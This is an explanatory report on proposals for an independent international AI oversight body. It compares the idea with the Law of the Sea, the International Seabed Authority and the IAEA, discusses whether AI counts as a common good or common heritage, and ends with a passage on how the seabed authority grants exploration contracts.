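# Proposals for an independent international AI body modelled on the Law of the Sea and other global commons regimes

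## The proposal and the regimes it borrows from

A number of lawyers, officials and researchers have proposed an independent international AI body, which states would create by treaty to supervise the development of the most capable AI systems. It would have its own staff and legal powers. Depending on the version, it could license large training projects, send inspectors into data centres, or pass some of the gains from AI to countries that have no AI industry. It would answer to the states that joined the treaty. AI companies would have to give it information and follow its rules, but they would not run it. Its advocates usually model it on existing bodies, above all the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which controls mining on the deep ocean floor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons.

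The United Nations has no AI body of this kind yet. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement among countries. Neither can refuse a company permission to train a model. Seeking something stronger, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026 to agree by 2027 on a multilateral framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). Two months earlier, President Trump had convened technology executives who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, nearly the opposite of what Guterres proposed.

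The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A company or state laboratory that trains one is a frontier developer. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model performs well. The number of arithmetic operations this takes, which is enormous and requires specialised chips, is called training compute. Regulators favour compute as a measure because they can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a type of rule known as a compute threshold. Many leading developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, so they can still change or withdraw a model. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download and run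 the model, and cannot recall the copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing off such models may make the world less safe. But open-weight models are also harder to supervise, because no single operator controls them after release.

### How the deep seabed got an authority

The seabed regime began in August 1967, when the Permanent Mission of Malta to the United Nations submitted its *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (1967). In it, Malta warned that technically advanced countries would soon be able to divide the ocean floor among themselves for military installations and minerals. Malta wanted a treaty that would forbid national appropriation, reserve the seabed for peaceful purposes, and direct the net financial benefits mainly to the development of poor countries. It also wanted an international agency to hold jurisdiction "as a trustee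 for all countries" and control all activities on the seabed.

Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, made the case to the Assembly's First Committee on 1 November 1967. Much of the speech, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), is about manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of ore that lie loose on the ocean floor. Relying on a 1965 book by John Mero, Pardo said the Pacific's nodules held enough copper for 6,000 years of world consumption, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. He said a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metal worth between $40 and $100.

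Pardo argued that existing law encouraged whoever had the technical competence to take the seabed, and that the result would be a scramble bigger than the colonial one in Africa and Asia. "The strong would get stronger, the rich richer", and even among the rich, two or three powers would pull away from the others. He reviewed the UN agencies that already dealt with the sea, including the IAEA, and concluded that their surveys and recommendations did nothing to relieve the pressure for national appropriation. An American congressman had asked of Malta's proposal, "why the rush?" Pardo conceded that national appropriation might be inevitable, but thought governments should at least consider international control "before events take an irreversible course". People who want an AI treaty now make much the same argument, that a few actors are about to gain a lasting advantage from a new technology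 and that agreement will be harder once they have it.

The UN General Assembly formed a committee of 35 states, which had grown to 91 by 1973. On 17 December 1970 the Assembly adopted Resolution 2749, the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor*. The resolution made the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". No state or person could appropriate any part of it or claim sovereignty over it. Exploration and mining were to benefit everyone, with particular regard to developing countries, and a treaty "of a universal character" was to create the machinery to put these principles into effect. The resolution passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions (UN General Assembly voting record).

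The vote settled less than that tally suggests. A General Assembly declaration of this sort does not bind states the way a treaty does, and Jain (2025), in *Common Heritage of Mankind*, notes that the drafting history gives the central phrase no explicit meaning. States could vote for common heritage while disagreeing about what it would require of them, and they spent the next decade working that out. The conference that was to write the treaty opened in December 1973. Pardo was not in the Maltese delegation, because Malta had a new government with other priorities. The conference produced the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which states signed at Montego Bay, Jamaica, on 10 December 1982. Part XI of the convention calls the deep seabed "the Area", repeats that it is common heritage, and creates the ISA to manage it.

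UNCLOS came into force only in 1994, together with a second agreement. Pecoraro and Shah (2026) judge in *Governance Challenges of Deep Seabed Mining* that this agreement significantly weakened the provisions meant to secure developing countries a part in the mining. Pardo had wanted common heritage to cover ocean space as a whole, but he got, in a phrase that Jain quotes, "ugly little rocks lying in the darkest depths of all creation". Malta's foreign ministry recalls in *How one Maltese diplomat gave the world the law of the sea* that he came to think the convention had failed the developing nations it promised to help.

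Pardo's forecast about mining was also badly off. He was asking what companies could exploit on a large scale within ten years. Almost sixty years later, Pecoraro and Shah count 31 exploration contracts and describe an industry still trying to move from exploration to exploitation. Diplomats could take 27 years to get from Pardo's speech to a treaty in force because the industry they were regulating had not arrived. Frontier AI, by contrast, is already a large business, and Guterres has asked for a framework within about a year.

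### Commons, public goods and common heritage

Advocates of an AI body use several phrases built on "common" or "public", which are easy to confuse. The global commons are areas outside any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas, the deep seabed and outer space. Antarctica is usually included too, although seven states claim parts of it.

A public good is an economic concept that doesn't depend on borders. Economists classify goods by whether they are excludable, meaning the supplier can keep people from using them, and rival, meaning one person's use leaves less for others. A public good is neither. *Space Sustainability* (2026) applies this classification to space and finds private goods, club goods (excludable but not rival), common resources (rival but not excludable) and public goods within the same commons. Knowing that a place is a commons is therefore not enough to identify its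 economic problem. A manganese nodule, for example, is rival because once one company lifts it, no other company can.

Writers on AI also use both terms more loosely. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, distinguishes "open", which describes a system's licence, from "public good", which describes who really benefits from the system. His use of "public good" is closer to what philosophers call the common good, an ethical term for something that should serve everyone, whoever owns it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes its idea of a commons from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that bounded communities managed under their own rules. The paper extends her analysis to training data, model weights and pooled computing power. An Ostrom commons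 has members, can exist entirely within one country and needs no treaty.

Common heritage of humankind is a legal principle best understood through two older Latin categories, which Kiss (1985) sets out in *The Common Heritage of Mankind*. *Res nullius* is a thing that belongs to nobody and that anyone may take, like wild game. *Res communis* belongs to everybody, so all may use it and none may own it. Lawyers argued for centuries over which of these the high seas were. According to Kiss, the sea itself is *res communis*, while the fish in it are *res nullius* and become the property of whoever catches them. Pardo saw that if the same rule applied to minerals, so that nobody could own the seabed but anyone could keep what they dug up, the countries with the best machines would get nearly all of them.

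The common heritage principle closes that gap by covering the resources as well as the place. Jain lists the features that lawyers usually associate with it. Nobody may acquire the area or its resources, humankind as a whole holds the rights to them, and a common institution manages them. Use must be peaceful and must protect the environment. States share the benefits equitably, with attention to poorer countries. Lawyers disagree about whether the principle binds states that never joined a treaty containing it. The International Law Association held in 1986 that it had become part of public international law, but other scholars find it too vague and too little practised to count as customary law.

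Common concern of humankind is a much weaker idea than common heritage. Negotiators put it into the preamble of the 1992 climate convention. It makes a problem a legitimate concern for everyone and gives states a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't transfer property or put an authority in charge of the atmosphere. The choice between the two ideas matters greatly for AI, because only a claim of common heritage extends to what companies own.

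These ideas apply to very different degrees in the four areas that advocates cite. On the high seas, ships of every state may sail, fish and lay cables, and no state may claim the water. There is no general licensing authority, and in Kiss's scheme the resources go to whoever takes them.

The Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, lies under 54 per cent of the world's oceans, according to the International Seabed Authority (ISA). Its regime applies the principle of common heritage more fully than any other in force. Humankind as a whole holds the rights to the Area's minerals, and a company may explore or mine there only under a contract with the ISA.

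Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. They froze their territorial claims without giving them up, agreed to keep the continent peaceful and open to science, and allowed one another to carry out inspections. The treaty doesn't contain the phrase "common heritage", though Kiss thought the Antarctic system met the criteria.

The legal regime for outer space is closer to that of the high seas. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating any part of space, but it doesn't establish common management, and it bans only weapons of mass destruction from orbit. A 1979 agreement declared the Moon common heritage, but Jain points out that none of the space powers has joined it.

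### Why the atomic energy agency is a different kind of model

The IAEA does not belong on that list. It dates from 1957 and supervises a technology inside countries, with their consent, rather than a commons. A uranium enrichment plant stands on a state's territory, under that state's laws, and is owned by the state or a company. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how states made their political and legal commitments in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, while the IAEA provides independent verification.

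The two kinds of regime get their authority in different ways. The ISA grants access to something that no state or company owns, so applicants come to it for a right they cannot otherwise get under the convention. The IAEA asks states to let inspectors into places they already control, so states need a reason to agree, such as help with civilian nuclear power or assurance about their neighbours. Pardo treated the two problems separately. Elisabeth Mann Borgese's introduction to his *The Common Heritage* (1975) recounts that in 1970 he warned the General Assembly that new enrichment techniques could contribute to weapons programmes, and pressed for effective international safeguards, the kind of tool the IAEA uses.

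On this distinction, frontier AI looks much more like uranium enrichment than like mining seabed nodules. Data centres stand on national territory, and developers own or rent the chips and keep the weights. A developer needs nothing from an international body before it starts training. The seabed regime can still serve as a model, because a treaty can copy its voting rules or revenue-sharing system without copying its legal basis. The legal basis for an AI body has to come from somewhere else, most plausibly from states agreeing to regulate activity on their own territory.

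Nuclear comparisons dominate the debate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that academics, companies, states, the Pope and Guterres called for an "IAEA for AI" in mid-2023. By September 2026 the nuclear comparison had entered the contest to succeed Guterres, according to the headline of AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Authors often combine models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, finds the IAEA alongside the civil aviation organisation, the climate science panel and the European particle physics laboratory CERN.

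Combining regimes sometimes obscures what a model was for. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has a table of lessons from other sectors that lists UNCLOS under aviation and maritime transport, next to conventions on ship safety and air travel. The lesson it gives is that AI needs harmonised standards and continuous oversight. This suits ship safety, where governments apply common standards to vessels on their own registers. It has little to do with the deep-seabed regime, the part of UNCLOS best known to people who write about commons, and would not help a reader who wanted an AI version of the ISA.

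### Nemitz's case for the Law of the Sea

Paul Nemitz made the most direct argument for using the Law of the Sea as a model. Nemitz, a principal adviser at the European Commission's justice department who had earlier led its reform of EU data protection law, spoke at a roundtable on an "AI International Accord" on 28 April 2021. In *Paul Nemitz speech at the AI International Accord Roundtable*, he said the Law of the Sea was the right model for such an accord. The event's programme is in *World Leader in AIWS Award and AI International Accord Roundtable* (2021), from the Boston Global Forum, a think tank that former Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis co-founded.

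He first argued that an AI accord will work only if as many countries as possible join, and that UNCLOS is "the biggest binding convention of the United Nations". It is not the biggest by number of parties, since the climate convention has more. Pecoraro and Shah count about thirty states outside UNCLOS. The United States, home to several of the leading frontier developers, is one of them. "Bringing the leading AI powers into the treaty" discusses the implications of its absence.

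Nemitz also admired the timing. States wrote binding rules for a largely unexplored space because they understood that a new frontier would otherwise bring conflict. He contrasted this with AI policy, where governments kept repeating non-binding principles of the sort found in ethics codes. He is right about the order of events on the seabed, where the rules came before the mining. The section "Licensing: how the International Seabed Authority grants permission" covers how well rules written that early have served the authority that must apply them.

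His remaining reason was that the convention has a court and a system for settling disputes, which in his view "works fairly well". "Settling disputes and enforcing decisions" examines whether that system would work as well for disputes about AI.

Nemitz praised UNCLOS as a piece of treaty-making, for its reach, its early binding rules and its court. None of these reasons depends on AI being a commons, so someone who thinks common heritage does not suit software at all could accept them. His argument does depend on states being willing to make treaties of this size, which he himself doubted. In December of the same year, Nemitz (2021) said in *Paul Nemitz speaking at the Boston Global Forum* that the agreement needed for international cooperation was "ever less forthcoming".

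## Whether AI is a common good, and what would follow

Nemitz could recommend the Law of the Sea as a model without saying whom AI belongs to. Other advocates of international control start from the claim that AI is a common good and conclude that states should manage it together. At least four arguments lead to this view. Writers often conflate them, although they rest on different premises and justify different things.

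### Four arguments for treating AI as common

One argument for treating AI as a common good is that developers train models on text, images and scientific knowledge that an enormous number of people produced. The argument is that when many people create something valuable together, a few of them should not keep all of it, so AI, or at least a share of what it earns, belongs to everyone. Jalal Awan's *Rethinking AI from geopolitical chessboard to shared commons* describes AI as a common good that its users around the world help to create. Pope Leo XIV makes a narrower claim about data in *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI that he signed on 15 May 2026. He calls data "the product of many contributors", wants people to manage it as a shared good, and thinks its ownership cannot be left to private hands alone. Mathias Risse, a Harvard philosopher who wrote a commentary on the encyclical,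 agrees. He thinks American law is wrong to treat data as a private commodity when so many people contribute to it.

This argument supports a common claim to the training data much better than one to the models, because developers also contribute engineering, chips and a great deal of money. Similarly, a historian who works from a public archive owns the resulting book but not the archive. The argument also favours those who contributed most, so people who rarely write online, or whose languages barely appear in the training data, would have the weakest claim. Many of them live in the poor countries that common heritage was meant to help. An advocate could reply that the shared contribution includes centuries of human knowledge as well as recent web pages. By that reasoning, though, nearly every industry would owe everyone a share.

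The argument from risk doesn't depend on who made AI. Suppose an advanced system could do serious harm far from where it is built. Most of the people exposed cannot vote in the developer's country and have no influence over the company. If it is wrong to impose a grave risk on people without giving them a say, these people are entitled to a say in whether and how developers build such systems. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, observe that technologically less developed countries are fully exposed to the risks but don't benefit directly in the way the United States does. *Fraternity in the age of AI*, a 2025 appeal to Leo XIV and world leaders from a roundtable of scholars and technology experts, says that nobody should develop superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, without "clear and broad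 public consent" and a scientific consensus that it will be safe.

Lawyers have tried to give this a legal basis. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes an international convention based on negative rights, or rights not to be harmed or interfered with. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle already requires states to respond to potentially severe dangers to human health, even without conclusive evidence of how likely those dangers are, and to cooperate in doing so.

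Of the four arguments, this one makes the best case for regulation, but it doesn't support a claim to ownership. People living downstream from a chemical plant in another country can demand safety rules, but that doesn't entitle them to shares in the plant. The argument is also weaker if the risk is small. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely can reject the argument and still believe companies owe the public something for its data.

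In *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the "International Law Supremacy" Principle* (2018), the Greek international lawyer Themistoklis Tzimas divides the development of AI into phases. An AI system is at first a *res*, a thing that somebody owns, and may eventually become an autonomous being with legal personhood. In the "intermediate phase", it produces inventions and other creations that do not result, directly or indirectly, from its original programming. Tzimas thinks people deserve a patent only for what is causally connected to their programming, so the developer has no good claim to these creations. The system cannot own them either, because it is not yet a person. He concludes that both the creations and the increasingly autonomous systems should become *res communis*, the property of everybody. He adds that the technology is too important to leave to companies seeking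 profit or to self-interested states.

The weak point is the causal claim. A farmer owns a cow's calves without having designed them, and a developer could say the same of whatever its model produces after costly training. Even if the claim holds, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an invention without an owner can enter the public domain, where anyone may use it and nobody manages it. Tzimas himself suggests at one point that the answer may be no patent at all. Some people who want an international body would also reject the idea that AI is on its way to personhood. *Fraternity in the age of AI* states that AI systems remain "legal objects, never subjects".

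Leo XIV bases his main argument on the universal destination of goods, the Catholic teaching that God gave the earth's goods to the whole human family, so every person has a right to use them. Private property is legitimate as a way of looking after those goods, but it always ranks below their purpose of serving everyone. Leo XIV adds that these goods now include patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. If a few people hold these without adequate sharing and access, they violate the principle. He concludes that everyone should have access to the technologies and to the education needed to use them.

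Adding algorithms to the list is the contestable step, because people have to make them and may make fewer if they must share the proceeds, whereas soil and water existed before anyone claimed them. Leo XIV can answer that the Church never regarded property as absolute. His conclusion is also milder than it first sounds, because it leaves ownership in place. A company that kept its model secret but offered it cheaply everywhere might satisfy much of what he asks about access. It would satisfy less of what he asks about power, since he also objects that a few people decide who can train models and who is "merely subjected to them". Readers who don't share his theology need another basis for the premise. Risse offers one by treating data as a social fact, meaning that society produces it and considerations of justice therefore apply to it.

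### Which parts of AI are public goods

Whether AI is a public good depends on which part of AI is meant. Economists classify public goods by rivalry and excludability, a test that goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public spending. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* adds, following Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, that both properties come in degrees.

| Part of AI | Does one use leave less for others? | Can the holder keep others out? | Economic type |
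|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Closed model weights | No | Yes, until they leak | Club good |
| Open model weights | No | No | Public good |
| Published methods | No | No | Public good |
| Training data | No | Sometimes | Club or public good |
| Protection from catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

A chip training one model cannot train another at the same time, and its owner can refuse to lend it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) puts research funding and specialised talent in the same category. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* calls computing power "trivial to meter and to deny", and therefore predicts that it will normally be privately controlled, with pooling the exception.

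Weights are different because they are information. The first copy is very expensive to produce, but further copies cost almost nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies them as non-rival, and as excludable until somebody leaks them. That makes a closed frontier model a club good, like a streaming service. If the developer publishes the weights, they become a public good by the economic definition, but a country may still get little from them without the chips, data and expertise to use them.

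Access to a running model is more rival than the weights are, since every answer uses chip time. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025), which calls language models "quasi-public goods", tries to measure this for OpenAI. It uses service status reports and licensing agreements to score the company on a scale from 0 to 1, with non-rivalry falling from 0.95 to 0.45 over three stages and non-excludability from 0.85 to 0.25. The exact figures don't mean much, but the declines do reflect OpenAI's move from publishing its research to selling access.

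A published training method is a public good because anyone can read it and nobody can withdraw it. A method that its developer keeps secret is a club good for as long as the secret lasts. Training one model on a web page leaves the page intact for the next, but some training data is easier to restrict than other data. Anyone can copy an open encyclopedia, while a newspaper can put its archive behind a paywall and sue over copyright.

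The slogan that AI is a public good is therefore wrong about closed frontier models, which most advocates of an international body want to regulate. This should not trouble these advocates much, because frontier AI would be much harder to govern if it were non-excludable. A developer that can shut out customers can also shut out dangerous users, and governments can enforce limits on chips if they can count them.

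The term "public good" fits AI safety. If a precaution stops an AI system from helping someone start a pandemic, it protects people in every country, including countries that paid nothing for it. Protecting one person also leaves no less protection for anyone else. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish this protection from the resources used to provide it, such as computing power and expert staff, many of which are private goods.

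Public goods invite free-riding. Suppose a safety measure costs a state *c* and gives each of *n* states a benefit *b*. The world gains whenever *nb* is greater than *c*, but a self-interested state will pay only if *b* is greater than *c*. If the cost is 10 and each of 190 states would gain 1, the measure is worth 190 to the world, but no self-interested state would pay for it. The economist Mancur Olson noted that some actors are an exception because they gain so much from a public good that they will pay for it whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply this exception to AI, where the United States and China might each have enough to lose from a catastrophe to act alone.

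Competition makes this less likely. A state that slows its own developers pays for the precaution and may also lose its technological lead, so *c* is larger than the cost of the safety work alone. If a rival accepts the same limit at the same time, the state avoids much of that additional loss. This is a good reason for a treaty, even if AI companies own everything they have built.

Safety research and capability research overlap. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also make systems more capable, which gives states a motive to keep them private. The protection these measures provide is still a public good, even if states withhold the knowledge behind it.

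Hausenloy and Dennis describe the same problem as a tragedy of the commons. In the standard example, each herder keeps all the gain from adding another animal to a shared pasture but bears only part of the damage, so together the herders ruin it. For AI, Hausenloy and Dennis define the commons as "society's capacity to benefit from AI without tipping into disaster" and compare it with the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. This is a clever way to find a commons in an industry full of private property, because the shared resource is society's tolerance for disruption and the models can remain privately owned.

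The comparison with emissions holds better for AI's gradual harms than for its sudden ones. Emissions add up, so an agreement covering 90 per cent of them would bring most of the benefits of a complete one. Job losses or disinformation caused by AI might add up similarly. But a single developer outside an AI treaty could conceivably cause a catastrophe, however careful everyone else was.

### Testing AI against common heritage

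Tzimas wants the legal regime of common heritage to apply to AI, as well as the ethical idea. He admits that AI is not a space like the high seas or Antarctica, but thinks states could borrow the rules. He takes five elements from a 1986 article by the legal scholar Christopher Joyner: nobody owns the common heritage, the international community manages it, all share the economic benefits, it is used peacefully, and research is open to all.

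The list is not settled. Christopher Mirasola, in *Common Heritage as Public Trust* (2024), finds only three commitments that one can reasonably attribute to the doctrine: states may not claim sovereignty, humanity must benefit at least minimally, and use must be peaceful. Scholars still disagree about whether common heritage requires an international organisation. Mirasola also notes that Joyner, Tzimas's source, called common heritage "merely a philosophical notion" that might one day become law.

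The ban on ownership is the common heritage rule that fits frontier AI worst. When the General Assembly declared the seabed common heritage in 1970, nobody was mining it commercially, so the declaration blocked future claims. AI chips and model weights already have owners, who would lose their property under the same rule. Governments could expropriate it, presumably with compensation, but the most valuable property is in the countries least likely to agree to this.

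*The Common Heritage of Mankind: A Bold Doctrine Kept Within Strict Boundaries* mentions an early proposal that nuclear resources be collectively owned and managed, which is a precedent for treating a technology as a common good. States later created the IAEA, under which they kept their reactors and let inspectors in. Anyone proposing common ownership of frontier AI would have to explain why it would succeed when the nuclear proposal did not.

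Common management is more feasible, since states can delegate authority by treaty without giving up title to anything. They could limit that authority to training runs above a compute threshold, leaving out ordinary software. But if common management is part of the definition of common heritage, it is circular to argue that AI needs a common manager because it is common heritage. Advocates would have to justify the common manager before they could classify AI that way.

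The benefits of AI are in one respect easier to share than those of the seabed, because two countries can use the same model, provided someone supplies the chips, while a mineral nodule can go to only one of them. Developers can also charge for access, which creates revenue to share. "Sharing the benefits with all countries" discusses how to divide it. The 1994 agreement on seabed mining gives some reason for caution, since Mirasola notes that it ensured developed countries could block payments to developing ones.

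Limiting AI to peaceful use would require a lot from the leading AI powers. Frontier models are dual-use: the same system can serve civilian and military purposes. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help to repair a hospital's network or to attack it. Inspectors in Antarctica can look for a military base, but the military use of a model may leave no visible trace in the data centre. Leo XIV asks for something narrower than complete demilitarisation. He wants lethal decisions to remain under effective human control and people to be able to trace how a military system reached a decision. States might accept rules like these without agreeing to purely peaceful use, as they did when they accepted limits on weapons in orbit.

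Open research is the element that could do active harm. A published seabed survey shows other countries where the nodules are, but they still need ships and machinery to collect them. Publishing the weights of a frontier model gives the capability itself to anyone with enough chips to run the model. For this reason, Hausenloy and Dennis recommend stopping the open release of frontier models until the world has an acceptable system for deciding which risks to take. They also advise against "democratizing access" to frontier development, although they want poorer countries to have a greater voice in governing it.

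Khong and Su Wai Mon (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*, take nearly the opposite position and would free basic components of AI from intellectual property rights so that more people could experiment and build new applications. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also identifies dangers in restricting access. Political proposals are similarly divided. An opinion piece on the news site Common Dreams says that Xi Jinping has proposed "openness and shared benefit" as a principle of AI governance. It also reports that more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, diplomats and other leaders signed the Rome Declaration of 16 July 2026, which calls for a coordinated slowdown in frontier development. A slowdown is hard to maintain if anyone can download the latest model and improve it.

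A treaty could try to separate the two, opening safety findings, test methods and incident reports to everyone while protecting frontier weights. That seems the most sensible compromise, but because safety and capability overlap, someone would have to decide case by case what to publish. The compromise would also abandon the rule as Tzimas states it, since researchers would not have access to everything.

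Only part of the common heritage regime could apply to AI. An AI treaty could adopt common management and some sharing of benefits, but it would have to leave private ownership largely in place and restrict some research. Such a treaty might be worth having, but calling it common heritage would overstate what it provided.

### From a common good to an international body

People can accept that AI is a common good without wanting a new international organisation. Clean water and basic education should serve everyone too, and countries mostly provide them through their own ministries. Without one, governments can still make AI serve the public, for example by regulating developers on their own territory, taxing the profits and spending the money on public purposes, or requiring open licences.

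Khong and Su Wai Mon's title calls AI the common heritage of mankind, but the remedy they discuss is open access and open data licensing, which lets people reuse research and datasets freely. This requires changes in intellectual property practice, but no equivalent of the International Seabed Authority (ISA). It would improve access considerably, but would do nothing to stop a reckless developer and could give such a developer better research and data.

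National regulation deserves more credit than advocates of a global body usually give it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety rules developed first at national or regional level. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to American reforms before it influenced international standards. Starting locally also keeps it clear who is responsible, while responsibility for a global problem can easily go unassigned. The comparison with AI is imperfect because those industries could learn from accidents that did limited damage. If the worst AI accidents were global, there might be no chance to learn from the first one.

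To get from a common good to an independent international body, an advocate needs premises about harm and incentives:

1. Frontier AI could cause grave harm outside the country that hosts its developer.
2. The host country bears only part of that harm and gains from its developer's lead, so it will regulate too little if left to itself.
3. Developers profit when tests find their models safe, so others cannot rely on their word alone.
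4. Other countries cannot rely entirely on the host country's word either.

Together these support oversight by someone who answers neither to the developer nor to the host government alone. None of them depends on who owns AI or who contributed the data. The third supports independence from companies, but by itself it would justify only an independent national regulator, like those many countries have for medicines. The case for an international body rests on the second and fourth, which are also the easiest to dispute, because a large country with much to lose may regulate strictly for its own sake, and allies may trust one another's inspectors.

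The argument still leaves open what the body should do. Hausenloy and Dennis accept that AI risks cross borders, yet in 2023 they advised the UN to build norms and consensus and to leave technical regulation to others. They wrote that the UN was slow and lacked expertise and authority over private developers. Since frontier development was concentrated in very few countries, an agreement among those countries might cover most of it. They thought a binding global framework with audits could come after years of building capacity and trust. Their objection to giving the UN the job too early is compatible with all four premises.

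*Fraternity in the age of AI* makes the leap that Hausenloy and Dennis avoid. After a list of principles, it calls for a "binding international treaty" with red lines and for "an independent oversight institution with enforcement powers". Some of the principles clearly need an agreement among states, above all the demand that countries avoid an irresponsible race. Others do not. A single government can make companies liable for harm or forbid addictive design, and the appeal doesn't distinguish between tasks for governments and tasks for the new institution. ("Keeping the body independent of AI companies" considers what independence would require in practice.)

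A lawyer might accept the premises about cross-border harm but argue that AI is a common concern of humankind, like the climate, rather than common heritage. On this view, a data centre still belongs to its owner, but what happens in it is everyone's business if it can hurt everyone. Hausenloy and Dennis's comparison with the atmosphere fits this view, although they don't draw the legal conclusion themselves. The duty to cooperate that *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* derives from the precautionary principle also fits. Treating AI as a common concern avoids the dispute over expropriation and carries no presumption that research must be open.

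The drawback of common concern is that it gives poorer countries no property claim to a share of the benefits, so they would have to bargain for one or appeal to fairness. It also obliges states to do very little until they negotiate something more specific, and the slow progress of climate diplomacy suggests this could take a long time. Common concern is still the better fit for frontier AI, because the best argument for an international body is about danger, and the doctrine was made for shared dangers. It does not prevent states from creating a body with strong powers if they can agree to do so.

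Leo XIV doesn't choose between these legal doctrines, and he says more about international institutions than about any particular AI agency. He asks for "more effective international institutions" to protect the global common good, and for states and transnational institutions to set fair rules so that a handful of actors cannot decide everything about data and algorithms. He also wants negotiated rules for cyberspace and an international framework to restrain the arms race in AI weapons. He calls the United Nations essential but says its weaknesses show the need for "profound reforms".

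Risse thinks this is the encyclical's most important failing, because it provides "the architectural vision but not the scaffolding". Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical on industrial labour is the model for this one, endorsed trade unions, a specific institution that workers could join. Risse finds nothing comparable in *Magnifica Humanitas*. Leo XIV could have backed something like the EU's AI Act, called for international AI institutions with real authority, or explained how a commons for data would work. Risse wants to know which bodies should act, what powers they should have, and who they should answer to.

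He presses the point because he thinks rights-respecting AI governance needs legal reach, technological power and a commitment to human rights, and no major jurisdiction has all three. Moral appeals cannot supply what is missing. For more concrete proposals he turns to Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, who has called social media "a common resource for humanity, like the oceans". But Sánchez mostly proposed national and European law, including personal liability for the heads of platforms and a ban on social media for children under 16. He also announced a coalition of several European countries that would coordinate stricter rules. These measures are quite unlike the ISA, despite his comparison with the oceans.

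The criticism is fair, and Risse accepts that nobody should expect an encyclical to read like a regulatory white paper. But Leo XIV does offer one principle, subsidiarity, that can help with design. This long-standing part of Catholic social teaching holds that higher authorities should not take over what families, communities and lower levels of government can do themselves. By that standard, a global agency could handle problems that countries cannot manage alone, but not every dataset and school chatbot. The most plausible such problem is the risk that a frontier model will harm people in other countries.

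## Licensing: how the International Seabed Authority grants permission

The most direct power states can give an international agency to keep a dangerous AI model from being built is the power to refuse permission. The ISA has that power over deep-seabed mining. It has had exploration contracts in force since 2001 but has never permitted anyone to mine.

### From application to contract

The ISA works mainly through four organs. All parties to UNCLOS sit in the Assembly, which sets general policy and the budget and gives final approval to regulations. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) puts the membership at 172 states and a few others, including the European Union. The Assembly elects 36 members to the Council, which decides on applications. Council seats go to groups with different stakes in mining: large consumers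 of the metals, the biggest investors in seabed exploration, countries that export the same metals from mines on land, and developing countries with special interests. The rest ensure geographical balance. The Council elects the 41 members of the Legal and Technical Commission, who review applications and supervise contractors. The Secretariat, in Kingston, Jamaica, receives the applications and deals with contractors from day to day.

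Blue Minerals Jamaica, which wanted to explore for manganese nodules in the Pacific, followed the usual steps for a company. It first needed a sponsoring state, an ISA member that vouches for a company and must supervise it. Jamaica sponsored it. (Governments that apply for themselves have no sponsor, and governments and their ministries hold nine of the current contracts this way.) The company also had to submit a plan of work setting out where it would explore, what it would do there and how much it expected to spend.

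The ISA's Secretary-General received Blue Minerals Jamaica's application on 4 June 2020, according to DSM Observer's *ISA Council approves Blue Minerals Jamaica Limited’s plan of work for exploration* (2020). The Commission reviewed it in July, found that it met the requirements of UNCLOS, the 1994 agreement and the exploration regulations, and recommended approval. The Council approved it on 10 December, and the contract took effect in April 2021.

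Under the 1994 agreement, the Council must approve any plan the Commission recommends unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the voting chambers, which roughly follow the groups above. If the Council doesn't decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan counts as approved. The main hurdle is therefore the technical review of whether an application meets the criteria. A company that meets them can expect a contract regardless of whether more nickel is needed.

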